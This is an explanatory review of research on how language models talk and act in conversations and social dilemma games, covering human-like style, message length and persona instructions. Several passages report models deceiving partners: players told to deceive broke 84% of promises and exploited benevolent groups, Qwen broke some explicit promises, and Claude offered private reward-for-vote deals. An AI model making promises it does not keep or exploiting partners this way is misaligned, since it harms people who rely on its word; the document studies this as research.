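Ibrahim and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large in 960 conversations each. The conversations opened with messages meant to draw out human-like talk, such as a question about what the model enjoyed as a child. Another language model played the user for five turns. Three more models labelled the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them detected it.

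Only two of the 14 behaviours appeared in more than half of every model's replies: using words such as "I" and "my", and validation, which means treating the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate. Claims to have a body were much rarer. The four models had similar profiles, perhaps because their developers all train them to be friendly but not to claim a family or a childhood.

Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less common when the user wanted to plan a trip or a career. A model that is warm in a personal conversation may therefore be businesslike in a game for money, as GPT-5.2 was with Anwar and Georgalos's participants.

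For nine of the 14 behaviours, the behaviour first appeared after the opening turn in at least half of the conversations that contained it. This doesn't show that models become more human-like as they talk, because it would happen even if their style stayed the same. If a model shows a behaviour in a random 10% of its replies, about 41% of five-turn conversations will contain it, and in about three-quarters of those it will first appear after the opening turn. The result is still a good reason to test models over several turns.

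Human-like replies also tended to follow other human-like replies. One may encourage the next, or some topics may simply invite such replies throughout.

In their experiment with people, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed a highly human-like version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show many of the behaviours and a minimally human-like version to show few. Participants rated the highly human-like version 4.00 for human-likeness on a five-point scale and the other 3.25. People who had talked with the highly human-like version also described it in more human terms.

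Together, the behaviours affect how human a model seems. But the two versions differed in all of them at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. Some of the behaviours are also hard to recognise. Human raters agreed only 56% of the time on whether a reply showed empathy, barely more than chance.

### Larger differences among newer models

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with people who had given emotional support in text chats. The models talked with simulated users who revealed more or less about themselves as the conversation went on.

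All eight models were more empathetic and validating than the human supporters. As users revealed more about themselves, the models' replies showed empathy 18 to 50 percentage points more often than the humans' replies, depending on the model. The models also varied in how human they made themselves sound. On one measure, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the human supporters while the highest-scoring model scored far above them, so newer models are evidently not always more human-like.

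Models also differed in how often they talked about their own goals and deliberate actions. GPT-4.1 did so 17 points more often than the human supporters, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 6 points less often. This could matter in a social dilemma, because a promise is a statement about what the speaker will do. But Kwok and colleagues studied emotional support, where there is little reason to make promises.

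These eight models seem to differ more than the four from 2024, perhaps partly because they range more widely, from small open models to leading commercial ones. Three of the eight were also the judges that labelled the replies, which could have affected their own scores.

A model's style also depends on what the user has said before. Kwok and colleagues gave models matching messages after different conversations, and the replies differed significantly in about 14% of comparisons. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about having panic attacks and then moved on to practical matters. Several turns later, the user mentioned needing to find some project guidelines, and the model advised them to stop and ask for help if the search set off another attack.

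The same thing could happen in a repeated game. If a participant sounds anxious or hostile in the first round, the AI may still be responding to that several rounds later. Two people playing against the same model could therefore get quite different styles of conversation.

Other differences between models are more stable. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million replies from three smaller open models to questions posted on Reddit forums about seven countries. Ministral was the most likely to write as though it belonged to the country in question and to generalise about groups of people. Llama was the most restrained. These rankings held across the countries and topics studied.

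*HeartBench* (2025) measures how well models handle human-like conversation, not how often they attempt it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on independent judgement and recognising its own limits as an AI, while Gemini models did best on humour and building relationships. Most models were good at speaking in the first person but poor at showing curiosity.

### How much models write

None of these comparisons involved a social dilemma. To see how models talk when they have something to gain by cheating, researchers have had them play against each other. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, had pairs of AI players exchange one message each before every choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the average message lengths, in characters, in ten-round games whose length the players didn't know:

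| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 418 | 562 |
| English | 521 | 651 |
| Vietnamese | 582 | 723 |

Llama wrote 24–34% more than GPT-4o, depending on the language. Even GPT-4o's English messages were roughly 90 words long. Wang and colleagues' experiment limited messages to 20 words, and the median message between Anwar and Georgalos's human pairs was two words. In one-shot games, both models wrote about half as much. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels and so needs fewer characters.

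The researchers also told each AI player to be either cooperative or selfish. In one-shot games, pairs of cooperative players wrote longer messages than pairs of selfish ones, by 46% with GPT-4o and 30% with Llama. In repeated games, cooperative Llama players wrote only 7% more than selfish ones, and cooperative GPT-4o players wrote 10% less. The paper describes both models as following the same pattern, but they did so only in the one-shot games.

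Longer messages didn't reliably go with more cooperation. Talking generally improved the results of Llama pairs in Arabic and English but worsened them in Vietnamese, the language in which they wrote the most. Even so, their results were better in Vietnamese than in the other two languages. Talking made GPT-4o's results slightly worse in all three languages.

### Similar conduct, different talk

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that models can play a game alike but talk differently. Five AI players each received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a common pool, which grew by 60% before all five shared it equally. Each contributed token returned only 0.32 tokens to its contributor, although it was worth 1.6 to the group.

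The table shows how groups of five copies of the same model played when they couldn't talk. The last column counts messages per 100 turns across all of the paper's experiments that allowed private messages.

| Model | Contributed at least one token | Average contribution | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 4.0 |
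| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.0 | 32.1 |

Claude and GPT-4o contributed the same amount when they couldn't talk, but they used private messages very differently. In some versions of the game, the players elected a manager who could reward and punish the others. Claude offered private deals, such as a reward in return for a vote, about 20 times per 100 turns, while GPT-4o hardly ever did. Qwen offered deals almost as often as Claude, but it contributed nothing when it couldn't talk.

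Similarly selfish models also differed in how honest they were. Qwen broke 13.3% of its explicit promises to contribute. Grok was nearly as selfish as Qwen when there was no communication, but it rarely acted against what it said (0.9%).

Public messages usually helped. The share of turns in which a player contributed something rose from 59% without talk to 92% with public messages, averaged over the six models. With only private messages, each of which went to a single player, it was 70%. For Gemini, private talk was worse than silence:

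| | No talk | Private messages only | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed something | 55.5% | 31.5% | 99.5% |

Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages lead to side deals that nobody can enforce, while public ones create a standard that the whole group follows. This explanation is reasonable, but the drop may be due to chance. The paper reports two results, 96% and 55.5%, for Gemini groups that couldn't talk, apparently under the same conditions. A 24-point drop is unremarkable when two runs of the same test differ by about 40 points. According to the appendix, some conditions had as few as two trials, so one group that went badly could have caused the drop.

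A two-player Prisoner's Dilemma also has no distinction between public and private talk, because both players see every message. The result is more relevant to an AI that works with a team and can message its members separately.

### How talk repairs cooperation

Anwar and Georgalos suggested that talking throughout a game helps people recover after a defection, but their participants had little need of this with GPT-5.2. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested the idea with copies of Gemma 3 12B. They played a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each choice had a 10% chance of being reversed, the same error rate as in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment with people.

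In one game without talk, two players cooperated until one defected to see what would happen. Their moves then stopped matching, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a similar game with talk, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate afterwards, and both cooperated in round 18.

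More generally, after both players had defected, a player with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time without talk and 22% with it. If those chances stayed the same from round to round, the player would take about 11 rounds on average to return without talk, and between four and five with it.

Talk helped because these players' messages were usually honest. Players with neutral instructions lied in 1.1% of the rounds in which their next move could have exposed a lie, and players told to be benevolent never did. Players told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. They made these promises almost regardless of what they were about to do, so their partners could learn almost nothing from the promises.

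In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can punish a liar by defecting. This is harder in a group that shares a resource, because defecting also hurts everyone else. Although talk repaired cooperation between honest players, it made a group of this kind easier to exploit. In a four-player game with one deceptive player and three benevolent ones, talk raised the deceptive player's earnings from 3.8 to 7.1 points per round and lowered the others' from 2.1 to 1.4.

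All of these results come from one fairly small model, so other models may use talk differently after a breakdown.

### What instructions change

Designers can also give a model a personality, which may change what it says, how it acts, or both. Wang and colleagues' three personas changed both, which is one reason it is hard to tell what their participants were responding to.

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, studied only how models behaved. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against simple programmed strategies, such as Tit-for-Tat and unconditional defection. They gave each model scores from 1 to 5 on five personality traits and changed one trait at a time. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated.

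This result is less surprising given that the instructions translated each score into words. A model with an agreeableness score of 1 was told that it was "highly competitive and skeptical" and that it put its own interests first, while a model with a score of 5 was told that it was "highly cooperative and trusting". To a large extent, the experiment shows that models follow instructions to be cooperative or selfish.

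GPT-4o and GPT-5 followed the same instruction differently. With agreeableness set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated more than GPT-5 did with opponents that defected constantly or at random, and lost points as a result. A friendly persona that makes one model easy to exploit may therefore be safer with another.

The models in this experiment exchanged no messages, so it provides no evidence about their tone. In *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, a PsyPost news article about the experiment, Hedrih (2026) writes that personality steering mainly changes a model's tone, priorities and style of interaction, which may be true in general.

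*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) let models talk before they acted. Steering them towards agreeableness and conscientiousness made them lie less often. This was a change in conduct, because whether a message is a lie depends on what the speaker does next. Agreeableness also made them easier to exploit.

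Instructions can also change a model's words much more than its choices. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in an ultimatum game over €40, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The study assigned the models five levels of selfishness and asked them to justify each decision.

As the level of selfishness rose, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%. Among models proposing a split, the share of even offers also fell, from 91% to 17%. But models deciding whether to accept €8 out of the €40 did not act consistently with their language. Their language became steadily more selfish, while their acceptance rate rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% at the middle level, then fell to 75% at the highest.

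These explanations were written for the researchers, not for another player, but they still show that a designer can't judge how a persona will act from how it talks.

### From AI partners to human ones

Games between AIs show how much models vary in style, but not how that variation affects people. A message that persuades one language model to cooperate may not persuade a person, and vice versa.

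There is some evidence that models and people respond to different things. Seyedin and colleagues told some AI players that the others were human and some that the others were AIs. This changed the rate of cooperation by less than 5 points for five of the six models. In several of the experiments described earlier, people cooperated noticeably less when they believed their partner was a machine.

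To test whether a model's style affects how much people cooperate, researchers could randomly assign participants to talk with GPT, Claude, Gemini or another model, and have the same simple program choose every model's moves. They would have to give each model the program's rule so that it didn't promise moves the program wouldn't make. If people cooperated equally with every model, results from experiments with a single model would be much easier to generalise.
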